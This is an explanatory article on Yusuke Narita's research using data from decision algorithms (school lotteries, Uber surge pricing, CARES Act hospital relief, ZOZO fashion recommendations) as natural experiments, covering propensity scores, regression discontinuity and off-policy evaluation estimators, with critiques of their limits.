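# Yusuke Narita's machine learning research and its link to data-driven policy

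## Who Narita is and what his research asks

Yusuke Narita is a Japanese economist at Yale University who studies what researchers can learn from the data that decision-making algorithms generate. Companies and governments use such algorithms to choose advertisements, set taxi fares, allot school places and hand out relief money, and each run adds to a record of who got what and what happened afterwards. Narita uses that record to estimate the effect of a decision and the results that a different algorithm would have produced. He also has a following in Japan well beyond economics. The World Economic Forum's profile *Yusuke Narita* describes him as "one of the most widely known academics in Japan", and he has written a book on the future of democracy whose subtitle describes elections becoming algorithms and politicians becoming cats.

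### Yale, RIETI and Hanjuku-Kaso

Narita took his first degree at the University of Tokyo and his doctorate in economics at MIT. Until 31 March 2024 he was a visiting fellow at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a Japanese government research institute. RIETI's page *NARITA Yusuke* lists him as an assistant professor of economics at Yale as of that date. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) gave a Yale email address for him in October 2025, so he was probably still there, but the address doesn't show his rank or whether he holds the post in late 2026. He has continued his machine learning research, and the computer-science bibliography dblp, under *Yusuke Narita*, lists a 2025 conference paper on predicting how an algorithm will perform when conditions change over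 time.

Narita also founded and heads Hanjuku-Kaso, a Japanese startup that applies his methods for clients and partners. MIT Technology Review named him one of its innovators under 35 in Japan in 2020. It reported in *Yusuke Narita* that he ran the company by day and did his Yale research by night, and that he worked with tens of companies, municipalities and non-profit organisations. Academyhills, a Tokyo lecture forum, names some of them in *成田悠輔(なりた・ゆうすけ)*: the advertising company CyberAgent, the online fashion retailer ZOZO, the education company Gakken, and the cities of New York and Chicago. It describes the work as joint research and business.

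Narita has a commercial interest in this research, because CyberAgent and ZOZO are partners of his company, Hanjuku-Kaso, and he used both firms' data to test his methods. *自然実験としてのアルゴリズム* ("Algorithms as natural experiments"), a 2020 discussion paper by 成田 (Narita), 粟飯原 (Aihara) and colleagues that sets out the whole programme, shows the overlap on its title page. Three of its five authors list Hanjuku-Kaso as an affiliation and two list ZOZO's technology arm, with Shunsuke Aihara listing both. Everyone named there stands to benefit from a finding that the method works. That doesn't mean the finding is wrong, and the team released the ZOZO data and code so that outsiders could check it. Not all of Narita's work involves this interest, since his studies of Denver's schools and of relief money for American hospitals used neither firm's data.

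### The question, and why not just run a trial

When an organisation is thinking of replacing one algorithm with another, the obvious way to compare them is a randomised trial, which web companies call an A/B test. The organisation randomly assigns people to the old algorithm or the new one and sees which group does better. Narita asks whether it could get the answer without a trial, from data the old algorithm produced in normal use.

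Narita wants to avoid trials for practical and ethical reasons. He and his colleagues point out that a trial takes labour and money, and that participants may feel so unfairly treated that it sets off a public outcry. In an English column on the same work, *Machine learning as a natural experiment*, Narita, Aihara and colleagues add that trials are slow.

These reasons matter much more in some settings than in others. On a shopping site, a trial is often cheap and shoppers don't much mind which shirt they see first. ZOZO ran a week-long randomised experiment to check Narita's method. The discussion paper's opening example would be much harder to test this way. It describes an algorithm that picks out people on surveillance cameras for police to follow, with the crime rate as the measure of success. Few governments would want to tell citizens that the tracking software used in their district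 was chosen at random. The case for learning from existing data is therefore strongest for public decisions.

The fairness argument for Narita's approach is limited because existing data are informative only where the old algorithm already treated near-identical people differently, by lottery or by a sharp cutoff. Someone who missed a benefit by half a point also has a complaint. The approach avoids an additional experiment but does not remove the arbitrariness already in the old algorithm.

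### The causal vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a city offers free tutoring to every pupil who scored below 50 on an autumn test and wants to know how the tutoring affects spring scores.

The city is using a **decision rule**, a function *A(X)* that takes a person's recorded characteristics *X* and returns the probability of a given decision. Here *X* is the autumn score, and *A(X)* is 1 for scores below 50 and 0 for scores of 50 or more. A rule can also return a value in between, such as 0.3, which means the decision is made at random with a 30% chance.

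The **treatment effect** for one pupil is the spring score with tutoring, *Y(1)*, minus the spring score without it, *Y(0)*. Nobody can observe both scores for the same pupil, because each pupil is either tutored or not before the spring test. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method below uses the scores of other pupils to stand in for the missing one.

The tempting stand-in is everybody who went without tutoring. Suppose that tutoring adds 5 points for every pupil, that the weaker pupils would have averaged 40 without it, and that the stronger pupils average 65. The tutored group then scores 45, the rest score 65, and tutoring appears to cost pupils 20 points. The arithmetic splits into two parts:

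observed gap (−20) = treatment effect (+5) + gap that would have existed anyway (−25)

That last term is **selection bias**, the error an analyst makes when treated and untreated groups differed before the treatment. It can also make a programme look more effective than it is. In *Algorithm is Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2021) studied COVID-19 relief money for American hospitals. In a plain regression, each extra $1 million appeared to let a hospital take in 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Once they corrected for how the government had chosen the hospitals, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 *fewer* patients.

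A **randomised trial** prevents the bias. If a coin flip decides who gets a tutor, the two groups' average scores without tutoring would differ only by chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the groups grow.

Now suppose the city runs short of tutors and holds a lottery that gives pupils who scored below 40 an 80% chance of a tutor and those who scored from 40 to 49 a 30% chance. Winners are weaker on average than losers, so comparing all winners with all losers is biased again. But among pupils with the same odds, only luck separates winners from losers. The probability of treatment given a pupil's characteristics is called the **propensity score**, and the analyst can remove the bias by comparing pupils within each value of it, then averaging the comparisons. Even when the rule uses dozens of characteristics, the analyst has to match pupils only on this probability. The method doesn't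 work where the score is exactly 0 or 1, because everyone there got the same decision.

Some lottery winners never attend tutoring, and some losers hire a private tutor. The offer is still random among pupils with equal odds, but attendance is not. The analyst can then use the offer as an **instrumental variable**, which is something that changes who gets treated but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose 70% of winners and 10% of losers get tutoring, and winners score 3 points higher on average. The offer moved 60% of pupils into tutoring, so the average effect on those pupils is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points.

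The 5 points are the average effect on children who attend if offered a place and don't attend otherwise. Economists call this a **local average treatment effect**. It doesn't measure the effect on children who would have found a tutor anyway, or on those who would never have come. The calculation also assumes that losing the lottery doesn't discourage pupils in a way that directly lowers their scores, and that no family does the opposite of what the offer encourages. Neither assumption can be fully checked with the data.

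The last case is the strict cutoff at 50, with no lottery. A pupil who scored 49 got a tutor and one who scored 50 did not, though a single lucky guess could account for the difference. A **regression discontinuity** design compares pupils just on either side of the cutoff. It works if nothing else changes abruptly at 50 and pupils can't control which side they fall on. The estimated effect of tutoring holds for pupils near 50 but may be quite wrong for a child who scored 15.

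Uber's pricing had similar cutoffs. The ride-hailing company raised fares at busy times by a multiplier rounded to one decimal place, as Narita and colleagues explain, so a computed value of 1.249 became 1.2 and 1.251 became 1.3. Passengers in nearly the same traffic saw visibly different prices, and economists used the jump to measure how price affects demand for rides.

Lotteries and cutoffs are both **natural experiments** because they assign treatment as if at random among comparable people, though nobody designed them as trials. Narita and his Yale co-author Kohei Yata later built a single measure, the approximate propensity score, that covers both.

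### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes much of the confusion about this research. In machine learning it means a decision rule, the function *A(X)* in the tutoring example, while in government it means a public programme, such as the tutoring itself. "Off-policy evaluation", the standard name for predicting how an untried decision rule would perform, uses the machine-learning sense. The analyst evaluates a rule other than the one that was in use when the data were collected.

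A public policy and a decision rule are easy to confuse because a single case can involve both. The American hospital relief fund was a public policy, and the formula that determined which hospitals qualified was a decision rule within it. A city might learn from good data that a tutoring cutoff of 45 would raise scores more than a cutoff of 50, but it could not learn from the same data whether to spend the money on tutors or school meals, or whether test scores were the right thing to care about. MIT Technology Review quotes Narita's ultimate goal as "making educational, medical, and other public policies mechanical and intelligent", and it is fair to ask how far work on decision rules can advance that goal.

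### School lotteries, where the idea came from

Narita's line of work grew out of school admissions. *Research Design Meets Market Design* (*Econometrica*, 2017), which he wrote with Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Joshua Angrist, is about how cities allot school places by algorithm. Angrist later shared a Nobel prize for work on causal inference.

A widely used algorithm of this kind, deferred acceptance, works in rounds. Families rank schools, schools give priority to some applicants, such as those with a sibling already enrolled, and each child gets a random lottery number. Children first apply to their family's first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants up to capacity, using the lottery numbers to break ties, and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, where they may displace a child the school had provisionally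 kept. The process stops when no rejected child has a school left to try.

So school assignment is partly random, but it also depends on preferences and priorities, which are not random. Families who list a charter school (a publicly funded school that operates independently of the district) may differ from families who don't in ambition, information or how their child is already doing. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues framed the open problem as how best to separate variation due to the lottery from variation due to preferences and priorities.

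Their solution was the propensity score, which in this case is a child's chance of getting into a charter school. Take a simplified district where each child has one lottery number between 0 and 1, and low numbers win. A popular traditional school fills up at 0.3 and a charter school fills up at 0.6. A child who lists the charter school first gets in with any number below 0.6, a 60% chance. A child who lists the traditional school first and the charter school second gets into the charter school only with a number between 0.3 and 0.6, a 30% chance. A child with guaranteed priority who lists the charter school first has a 100% chance, so researchers can't use that child's admission to measure the school's effect.

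Another child with a completely different list may also have a 30% chance of a charter place. The researcher can group the two children even though their families have little in common, because among children with equal chances, only the lottery number determines who gets the seat. Since the algorithm is a written procedure, the researcher can work out each child's chance by rerunning the match with new lottery numbers and counting how often the child gets a charter seat.

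Earlier studies often looked only at children who had ranked a given school first. This excludes the child with the 30% chance above, even though the lottery randomised that child's assignment too. In a working-paper version, Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2015) wrote that their approach maximises the number of students and schools that researchers can study using random assignment.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues applied the method in Denver, where a single system assigned pupils to both charter and traditional schools, and measured how attending a charter school affected pupils' achievement. They found large gains. Their estimates were also more precise than those from the first-choice approach, and their average effect represented a broader set of applicants.

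This evidence is about as strong as one can get without designing a trial, but the Denver estimates cover only children who applied to charter schools and whose chances of a place lay strictly between 0 and 1. They also take the assignment system as given. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) distinguishes the effect measured in the Denver study, that of a school place on a later outcome such as a test score, from the effect of an intervention on the allocation of places itself. The second is harder to estimate because a seat that goes to one child is lost to another. A city that wanted to double its charter sector would need to know both effects.

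The same four economists then moved from lotteries to cutoffs. Some schools break ties by test score instead of random number, and *Breaking Ties* (2021) added regression discontinuity to the assignment framework to handle them. A school match takes in recorded characteristics (here, preferences and priorities) and returns a probability of each decision, so it is a decision rule like any other. Narita and Yata therefore treat the school research as one special case among many, alongside Uber's fares and the algorithms that choose what a website displays.

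## How a decision rule produces an experiment

Narita and Yata's argument starts from the observation that a decision rule can use only the inputs it receives. A loan officer may turn someone down because of something in the applicant's manner that also predicts default, and an analyst can't correct for it later because nobody recorded it. A credit-scoring program has only the recorded characteristics *X*, so two applicants with identical records have the same chance of a loan, even if they differ in other ways. If only one of them gets the loan, the difference must come from a random draw.

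Narita and Yata write *Z* for the rule's recommendation and *D* for the decision actually made, since a judge may jail a defendant whom a program advised releasing. Among units with the same *X*, *Z* is independent of the outcomes *Y(1)* and *Y(0)*, and also of how the judge would respond to either recommendation. That makes *Z* a candidate instrumental variable for *D*, but it must also affect the outcome only through *D*. If a high risk score also changed how the police treated a defendant after release, the instrument would be invalid, and reading the program's code wouldn't reveal the problem.

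None of this helps unless some units with the same *X*, or nearly the same, got different recommendations.

### Rules that randomise and rules that don't

Many web companies randomise on purpose, so that they keep learning about options that look second-best. 成田 and colleagues give the ε-greedy rule as an example: it usually picks the option with the best predicted result but, with a small probability ε, picks any option at random. Thompson sampling, which ZOZO used to recommend clothes, ties the odds to the evidence. In a common version, the program draws a plausible result for each option from a bell curve around its current estimate, then picks the option with the higher draw. With two options, the probability of picking option 1 is

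*A(x)* = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₀² + σ₁²) )

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the estimated results for a user with characteristics *x*, σ₁ and σ₀ are the uncertainties in those estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the estimates are 5 clicks per hundred views for advert 1 and 4 for advert 0, and the square root comes to 1. Advert 1 then appears 84% of the time. Users with these characteristics have been through a lottery with known odds, and an analyst can treat their data much like data from a trial.

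A deterministic rule assigns treatment without any randomness. A court's risk program, for example, may recommend jail for everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Uber's rounding was deterministic too. People with identical inputs always get the same treatment under such a rule, so the only useful comparison is between people with nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. As in any regression discontinuity, the analyst has to assume that nothing else changes abruptly there. That's easy to believe of Uber passengers in nearly identical traffic, but it is still an assumption. Under Thompson sampling, the program's own random numbers guarantee that treatment among people with identical inputs is independent of their other characteristics.

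Boundaries can also be hard to find. Suppose a program uses two inputs to sort defendants into three risk grades and recommends jail only for the top grade. An ordinary regression discontinuity on the grade may not work, because the grade takes only three values and nobody falls just below the threshold. But the rule still has a boundary in the two inputs, with defendants close to it on both sides.

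### The approximate propensity score

The ordinary propensity score is no help with a deterministic rule, because it is 0 or 1 for everybody. Narita and Yata's **approximate propensity score** is instead the average treatment probability among units almost identical to a given one:

*p(x)* = lim (δ → 0) of ∫ *A(u)* d*u* ÷ ∫ d*u*, with both integrals taken over the ball *B(x, δ)*

The ball *B(x, δ)* contains every point within distance δ of *x*. The measure resembles the local propensity score that *Breaking Ties* used for schools with test-score cutoffs, but applies to any rule an analyst can run.

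Suppose a rule treats everyone above 0 on a single characteristic, and the radius (or bandwidth) is 0.1. In one dimension the ball is an interval, so for a unit at 0.05 it runs from −0.05 to 0.15. Three quarters of that interval lies above 0, so the unit's score is 0.75. A unit at −0.05 has a score of 0.25, and units more than 0.1 from the cutoff have scores of 0 or 1. Once the radius falls below 0.05, the unit at 0.05 has only treated neighbours and its score becomes 1. As the radius approaches 0, only a unit exactly at the cutoff still has a score between 0 and 1, which is why analysts use a small fixed radius with real data.

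When a unit must meet several separate criteria to qualify, its score is the share of its ball that lies inside the qualifying region. A point on one boundary and well past the other cutoffs has half its ball inside, so it scores 0.5. A point where two boundaries cross scores 0.25, and a point where three cross scores 0.125.

Narita and Yata proved that, given smoothness, an analyst can learn the average effect of a recommendation at any interior point where the score is strictly between 0 and 1. They also proved that an analyst can learn the average effect for a whole region only if the score is within that range almost everywhere in the region. If, in addition, nobody responds to a recommendation by doing the opposite, the same data give the local average treatment effect of *D* itself.

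Every standard rule has at least some points with such a score, apart from trivial rules that treat everyone or no one. Narita and Yata therefore conclude that "the data from almost every algorithm identify some causal effect". This is correct, but under a deterministic rule the effect applies only at the boundary itself, where almost nobody falls exactly. If every input is a yes/no question, a deterministic rule produces no experiment at all. For example, a grant for all single parents with a disability has no cutoff that anyone could narrowly miss.

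### From the score to an estimate

The estimator takes four steps:

1. Rescale each characteristic to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a radius means the same thing in every direction.
2. For each unit, draw many random points from the ball around it, run the rule on every point and average the answers. This is the unit's simulated score *p*.
3. Keep only the units whose score lies strictly between 0 and 1.
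4. Run two-stage least squares, a standard regression method for instrumental variables, with the score as a control:

*D* = γ₀ + γ₁*Z* + γ₂*p* + error

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*D* + β₂*p* + error

The first equation measures how much the recommendation changed the treatment. The second uses only that change to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, β₁. Both equations include the score because units scoring 0.9 lie further into the treated region than units scoring 0.1 and may differ from them in other ways. With a single cutoff, the procedure reduces to a version of ordinary regression discontinuity.

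The method is convenient because the analyst can run the rule, even one with a hundred inputs, without working out where its boundary is. Because the estimator uses units near every part of the boundary, extra inputs don't slow its convergence as they do in many local methods.

A drawback of pooling is that one average covers people in very different positions. Pooling is common. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu (2025), in *Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, reviewed 82 published studies with two-dimensional boundaries and found that 76 reported a pooled average effect, while only five reported effects for separate points or segments. The differences hidden by pooling can matter in cases like the financial aid programme in *Boundary estimation in the regression-discontinuity design* (2025), which has both merit and need criteria. A student who narrowly missed on grades may have little in common with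 one whose family was slightly too rich.

The radius is also a matter of judgement. A wider ball brings in more units but more bias, and Narita and Yata offer no formula for choosing it, suggesting instead that researchers try several. Their proof for deterministic rules also assumes a smooth boundary, which rules made of separate cutoffs or decision trees don't have. They argue that a smooth curve can approximate a corner arbitrarily closely. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu later showed in *Estimation and Inference in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) that corners leave extra bias in estimators that measure the effect at a single boundary point using units' distances to it. That result doesn't cover pooled estimators like Narita and Yata's, but it is a reason to be careful near corners.

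To test the method with many inputs, Narita and Yata simulated a company that runs a small trial alongside a machine-learning rule. They generated 1,000 samples of 10,000 units, each with 100 characteristics. In each sample, a coin flip determined the recommendations for about 100 units, and predictions from a random forest (which averages many decision trees) determined the rest. The table shows the version in which the effect varied with units' characteristics. The target, the average effect on trial units that follow the recommendation, was 0.559.

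| Method | Units used | Typical error (root mean square) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated minus untreated | 10,000 | 0.634 | not reported |
| Trial units only | 100 | 0.399 | not reported |
| Score control, radius 0.1 | 1,274 | 0.173 | 95.0% |
| Score control, radius 0.5 | 3,993 | 0.114 | 87.1% |
| Score control, radius 1 | 5,561 | 0.163 | 37.4% |

Adding units near the rule's boundary cut the estimate's error by more than half compared with using the trial alone. But the radius with the smallest error gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. In the version where the effect didn't depend on characteristics, they contained the true effect only 69.6% of the time. The test conditions were also favorable, because units near the boundary had about the same average effect as the trial units, which an analyst with real data couldn't count on.

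### Relief money for American hospitals

The hospital relief money came from the CARES Act, the American pandemic relief law of 2020. Narita and Yata studied a $10 billion tranche for "safety net hospitals". An acute care hospital qualified if it met all three of these criteria:

- a disproportionate patient percentage, which measures how much of its care goes to low-income patients, of at least 20.2%
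- at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed each year
- a profit margin of 3.0% or less.

The government divided the money among qualifying hospitals in proportion to their number of beds times their disproportionate patient percentage, with a minimum of $5 million and a maximum of $50 million per hospital. Most got the minimum. Narita and Yata calculated eligibility and payments themselves from hospitals' 2018 cost reports, following the government's published method, so their funding figures are projections.

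Qualifying hospitals already differed from the others, averaging 54 more beds. With the score control and a radius of 0.05, which left 485 of 4,633 hospitals, the gap fell to 3 beds, and a joint test found no significant differences across the characteristics checked. At radii of 0.25 and above, the test did find significant differences, so estimates from those wider samples are less trustworthy.

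The main outcome was the number of confirmed or suspected COVID-19 patients in the week from 31 July 2020.

| Method | Change in patients per extra $1 million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | +5.58 | 0.68 |
| Regression controlling for the three criteria | +3.25 | 0.89 |
| Eligibility as instrument, no score control | +2.77 | 0.58 |
| Score control, radius 0.01 | −1.03 | 5.64 |
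| Score control, radius 0.05 | −3.10 | 4.99 |
| Score control, radius 0.075 | −4.08 | 4.57 |
| Score control, radius 0.25 | +0.15 | 1.59 |

In their introduction, Narita and Yata attribute the 3.25 to the uncontrolled instrument, but their results table lists 2.77 for it. The "patient" figures are also seven-day totals, so someone who stayed all week counts seven times. The plain regression's 5.58 is therefore about 0.8 occupied beds per day on average.

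These figures come from the December 2021 text, *Algorithm is Experiment*. In a revised discussion paper, *Algorithm as Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2024) again report that the money had little effect on COVID-19-related activity. The new title is more accurate because a rule is not itself an experiment, though an analyst can sometimes use it as one.

The controlled estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect was zero. At a radius of 0.075, the 95% interval runs from about 13 fewer patients to 5 more, which includes both the 2.77 and the 3.25. At 0.05, it also includes the 5.58. The intensive care estimates are more precise. At a radius of 0.1, the interval runs from about 1.0 fewer patients to 1.3 more, which excludes the plain regression's 1.67 but not the uncontrolled instrument's 0.95. So there is decent evidence that the plain regression exaggerated the benefit, but much weaker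 evidence that there was no benefit.

Narita and Yata repeated the analysis for each week until 2 April 2021, in case new beds and staff took time to arrive, and again found no substantial effect. They also found no significant differences between hospitals of different sizes and ownership types. The estimated effect rose among the hospitals with the lowest revenue during the winter surge, but they treat this result as only suggestive.

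Patient numbers are probably not the right test of this money. The law allowed hospitals to spend it on equipment, staff and temporary buildings but didn't require them to, and part of the purpose was to help hospitals at high risk of closing. A hospital that used its $5 million to cover wages and avoid bankruptcy would count as a failure by this measure unless it also admitted more COVID-19 patients. Admissions also depend heavily on how many people nearby fall ill. Closures, unpaid bills or staffing levels would have been measures closer to the money's purpose.

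Narita and Yata also see the result as support for the complaint that the money was poorly targeted. Their comparison does not justify that conclusion, because the hospitals near the boundary were not typical of those that qualified. They averaged about $46,000 of unpaid care per bed and a profit margin of −3%, compared with $76,000 and −7% for all qualifying hospitals. The study provides little evidence about the neediest hospitals, which lie far from the boundary.

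The application also doesn't match the theory, because the proofs cover a yes/no treatment, while funding is an amount. An effect "per $1 million" comes from comparing hospitals whose funding differed by about $14 million on average, so it may not describe what one additional million would do. Narita and Yata say they got similar results when they recoded funding as yes or no, but they don't print those results.

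### Objections to treating algorithms as natural experiments

The method requires the analyst to know the rule and be able to run it. The hospital formula was public, but Narita and Yata's courtroom example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. An outside researcher can't run it on invented defendants to see where its recommendation changes. Narita and Yata urge organisations to record their rules in a form that others can rerun, and to keep every recommendation even when a human overrides it.

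Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, explain why it matters to know the assignment probabilities. Suppose an analyst has measured everything that influenced a decision but doesn't know the probabilities behind it. If even one of those characteristics is continuous, no method can guarantee a good estimate, however large the sample, without further assumptions about how complicated the relationships are. Knowing the probabilities removes this problem. Aronow and colleagues name recommender systems as a possible source of this knowledge, but warn that companies generally don't record the assignment function. They say that saving each sampled unit's probability would be enough.

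Saving the probabilities would be enough for Thompson sampling. Under a deterministic rule, every saved probability would be 0 or 1, so the analyst would still need the program itself to find out who was close to the boundary.

Units may also manipulate their inputs. *rd2d* (2025), which describes software for boundary designs, requires that they haven't done so if they are to be compared across a cutoff. Narita and Yata list Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as another case their method could handle. But a family that knows the income limit may turn down extra shifts to stay under it, and families who do this probably differ from those just above it. Manipulation is much less of a concern in the hospital study, because the 2018 accounts predate the pandemic, so no hospital could have adjusted them to qualify.

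Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, raise broader doubts in a reply to a later version of the paper by Aronow and colleagues. They see no reason to regard recommender systems as exemplary natural experiments. They argue that a platform's probabilities are knowable only because the setting is artificial, since the platform has already reduced the world to a small set of options and measured responses. They add that an outsider could learn very little from a list of probabilities attached to anonymous user codes without definitions of the treatments and some way of linking the codes to real people. Large technology firms control that information, and mostly their own staff can use it.

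Dimmery and Munger also point out that engineers often add "business logic" that overrides the model's choice, so the model's probabilities don't fully determine what users see. They weren't criticizing Narita and Yata, but the likely answer is that the distinction between *Z* and *D* exists for this situation, with the model's choice as the instrument and what the user saw as the treatment. Dimmery and Munger anticipate this answer and object that it brings back the strict assumptions of instrumental variables, and that the resulting local effect may not be the one anybody wanted to know.

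Their objection about generalisation is the hardest to answer. Even a perfect trial measures the effect of one version of a treatment on one sample, in one place and at one time, and knowing the treatment probabilities doesn't show whether that effect applies more widely. Narita and Yata would probably accept this, since they claim only to estimate effects for the units their data cover. In the hospital study, those units are hospitals close to three cutoffs during one pandemic.

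## Predicting how an untried algorithm would perform

An organisation that wants to replace its algorithm needs to know the average result the new decision rule would get across all its users, ideally before any user encounters it. **Off-policy evaluation** estimates that average from logged data. For each past decision, the log records the user's characteristics *x*, the option *a* that the old rule chose, the probability of that choice, and the result *r*, such as a click (1) or no click (0). A simple average of the logged results would be misleading, because the log has no results for the options the old rule passed over and has most data on the options it favoured.

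### Three standard estimators

Yuta Saito, then an undergraduate in Tokyo, led the work comparing the main estimators on public data. *Large-scale Open Dataset, Pipeline, and Benchmark for Bandit Algorithms* (Saito, Aihara and colleagues, 2020) describes three basic ones. In the formulas below, *old(a|x)* and *new(a|x)* are the probabilities that the old and new rules choose option *a* for a user with characteristics *x*.

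The **direct method** trains a model on the log to predict the result of any option for any user, written *q(x, a)*. It then averages those predictions according to how often the new rule would choose each option *k*:

*V* = average over the log of Σₖ *new(k|x)* × *q(x, k)*

This is only as good as the model, and an analyst can't easily tell from the log how wrong the model is.

**Inverse probability weighting** needs no model. It gives a logged result more weight if the new rule would choose that option more often than the old rule did:

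*V* = average over the log of *w* × *r*, where *w* = *new(a|x)* ÷ *old(a|x)*

Suppose the old rule showed items A and B with equal probability. In 1,000 displays, each appeared 500 times, and A got 20 clicks while B got 10. The new rule would show A 80% of the time and B 20%. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each record of B gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The predicted click rate is (1.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) ÷ 1,000, or 3.6%, compared with 3.0% under the old rule.

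If the analyst knows the old probabilities, and the old rule gave some chance to every option the new one might choose, this estimator is right on average. But it becomes unstable when the new rule favours something the old rule rarely chose. Suppose the old rule showed B only 1% of the time and the new rule always shows it. Each record of B then has a weight of 100. If B's true click rate is 2%, about 82% of logs of 1,000 displays will contain no click on B, and the prediction will be zero. A single click would raise the prediction to 10%. The predictions would average the correct 2% over many logs, but a company usually has only one.

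The **doubly robust** estimator starts with the direct method's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes:

*V* = average over the log of [ Σₖ *new(k|x)* × *q(x, k)* + *w* × (*r* − *q(x, a)*) ]

In the first example, suppose a bad model predicts a 3% click rate for both items. The direct method then predicts 3.0% for the new rule. A got 5 more clicks than predicted and B got 5 fewer, so the correction is (1.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 3.6%. With enough data, the estimate approaches the truth if either the model or the probabilities are right. A good model also leaves smaller errors for the weights to magnify, but with a bad model the doubly robust estimator can do worse than plain weighting.

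### Two rules on one website

To find out which estimator works, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Many used simulations, which may not resemble a real website, or company data that nobody else could see. Yahoo and the advertising company Criteo had released large public logs, but each was collected under a single rule, so nobody could use them to check a prediction about a second rule.

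For seven days in late November 2019, Saito, Narita and their colleagues at ZOZO ran two rules on a panel of the ZOZOTOWN front page that recommended clothes by height and weight. Each time a visitor arrived, the site chose at random between a uniformly random rule and Thompson sampling, and the chosen rule picked three items to display. Narita and colleagues call this a "meta A/B test" because the algorithm is itself chosen at random. The Thompson rule had already trained for over a month, so the team treated it as fixed. It handled about nine in ten displays.

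The experiment covered three "campaigns", with separate lists of items:

| Campaign | Items | Records | Clicks under random display | Clicks under Thompson sampling | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 13.5 million | 0.35% | 0.50% | 43% |
| Men's | 34 | 4.5 million | 0.51% | 0.67% | about 31% |
| Women's | 46 | 8.6 million | 0.48% | 0.64% | about 32% |

Because visitors were randomly assigned to the rules, each observed click rate is a fair measure of that rule's performance. A researcher can hide one rule's results, predict them from the other rule's log, and compare the prediction with the actual results.

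The team released the log as the Open Bandit Dataset ("bandit" algorithms learn by trying options). According to ZOZO Research's *Data Release*, each of its 26 million rows records what was on display and in which position, the probability of that choice, whether the visitor clicked, and some coded features of the user. The team's software, the Open Bandit Pipeline, loads the data, includes the code for both rules, simulates other rules on the log and runs the estimators. A basic evaluation takes about ten lines of Python, and researchers can add their own estimators and compare them on equal terms.

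### The 40% gain and the larger gains predicted

In their 2021 English column, Narita and colleagues wrote that they had increased the click rate of ZOZOTOWN's fashion recommendations by about 40%. This is the "all" campaign's gain over random display, which they called the "old" algorithm. It amounts to 15 more clicks per 10,000 items displayed. Almost any rule that learned which clothes were popular would beat random display, so the figure doesn't show how much Thompson sampling would gain over a bestseller list or a selection by ZOZO's staff. The gain was measured directly in a live experiment, so it is evidence for Thompson sampling but doesn't show whether off-policy evaluation works.

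Narita and colleagues then used off-policy evaluation to look for an algorithm better than Thompson sampling. They predicted click rates for 12 candidates, combining six algorithm settings with two sets of user information. An upper confidence bound rule had the highest predicted click rate. This rule picks the item with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the item's predicted click rate plus α times the uncertainty in that prediction. It used each visitor's age, sex and length of membership, plus a measure of how well an item matched their past clicks. The table shows the rule's predicted click rate relative to Thompson sampling, with 95% intervals in brackets.

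| Campaign | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +64% (+33% to +101%) | −52% (−73% to −30%) |
| Men's | +65% (+53% to +77%) | +13% (−11% to +30%) |
| Women's | +57% (+43% to +70%) | −9% (−26% to +7%) |

The choice of α could therefore turn the best candidate into the worst. The highest of 12 estimates also tends to be high partly by luck. The same candidate came first in all three campaigns, though, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

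A bigger problem is that the check against the truth was much easier than this prediction. Both live rules chose items without using information about the visitor, so an estimator only had to get each item's average click rate right. The winning candidate personalises its choices, so predicting its performance requires click rates for particular kinds of visitor, and there is far less data on each. It also always picks the item it ranks highest. In the "all" campaign, its choice would match the random log on only about one record in 80, which leaves roughly 17,000 records and, at the random rule's click rate, about 60 clicks.

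In December 2020, Narita and colleagues said they were building the winning rule into the site and planned to publish its live performance. The April 2021 column says only that they had found ways to improve the algorithm further. The gains of 57% to 65% are predictions that only live click rates could confirm.

### How close the predictions came

Saito and colleagues tested the estimators by using each rule's log to predict the other rule's performance. They repeated each test with the week split in two, using one rule's log from the earlier part to predict the other rule's performance in the later part. The table gives the average error in the "all" campaign as a percentage of the true click rate. Switch-DR is a version of the doubly robust estimator that uses the model alone whenever a weight exceeds a chosen threshold.

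| Estimator | Predicting Thompson sampling, same period | Predicting Thompson sampling, later period | Predicting random display, same period | Predicting random display, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 23.4 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 29.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 5.1 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Doubly robust | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| Switch-DR, threshold 5 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
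| Switch-DR, threshold 100 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

The direct method did badly because its model predicted clicks no better than a constant average would. Assuming, without any analysis, that the new rule would match the old rule's click rate gives errors of about 30% and 43%, and the direct method was only modestly better. Plain weighting did well, which makes sense when the probabilities are known and there are only 80 items.

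An error of 9% is small enough to distinguish Thompson sampling from random display, since their click rates differ by 43%. It would not reliably distinguish two good rules that differ by 5%, which is a choice a company with a decent algorithm will often face.

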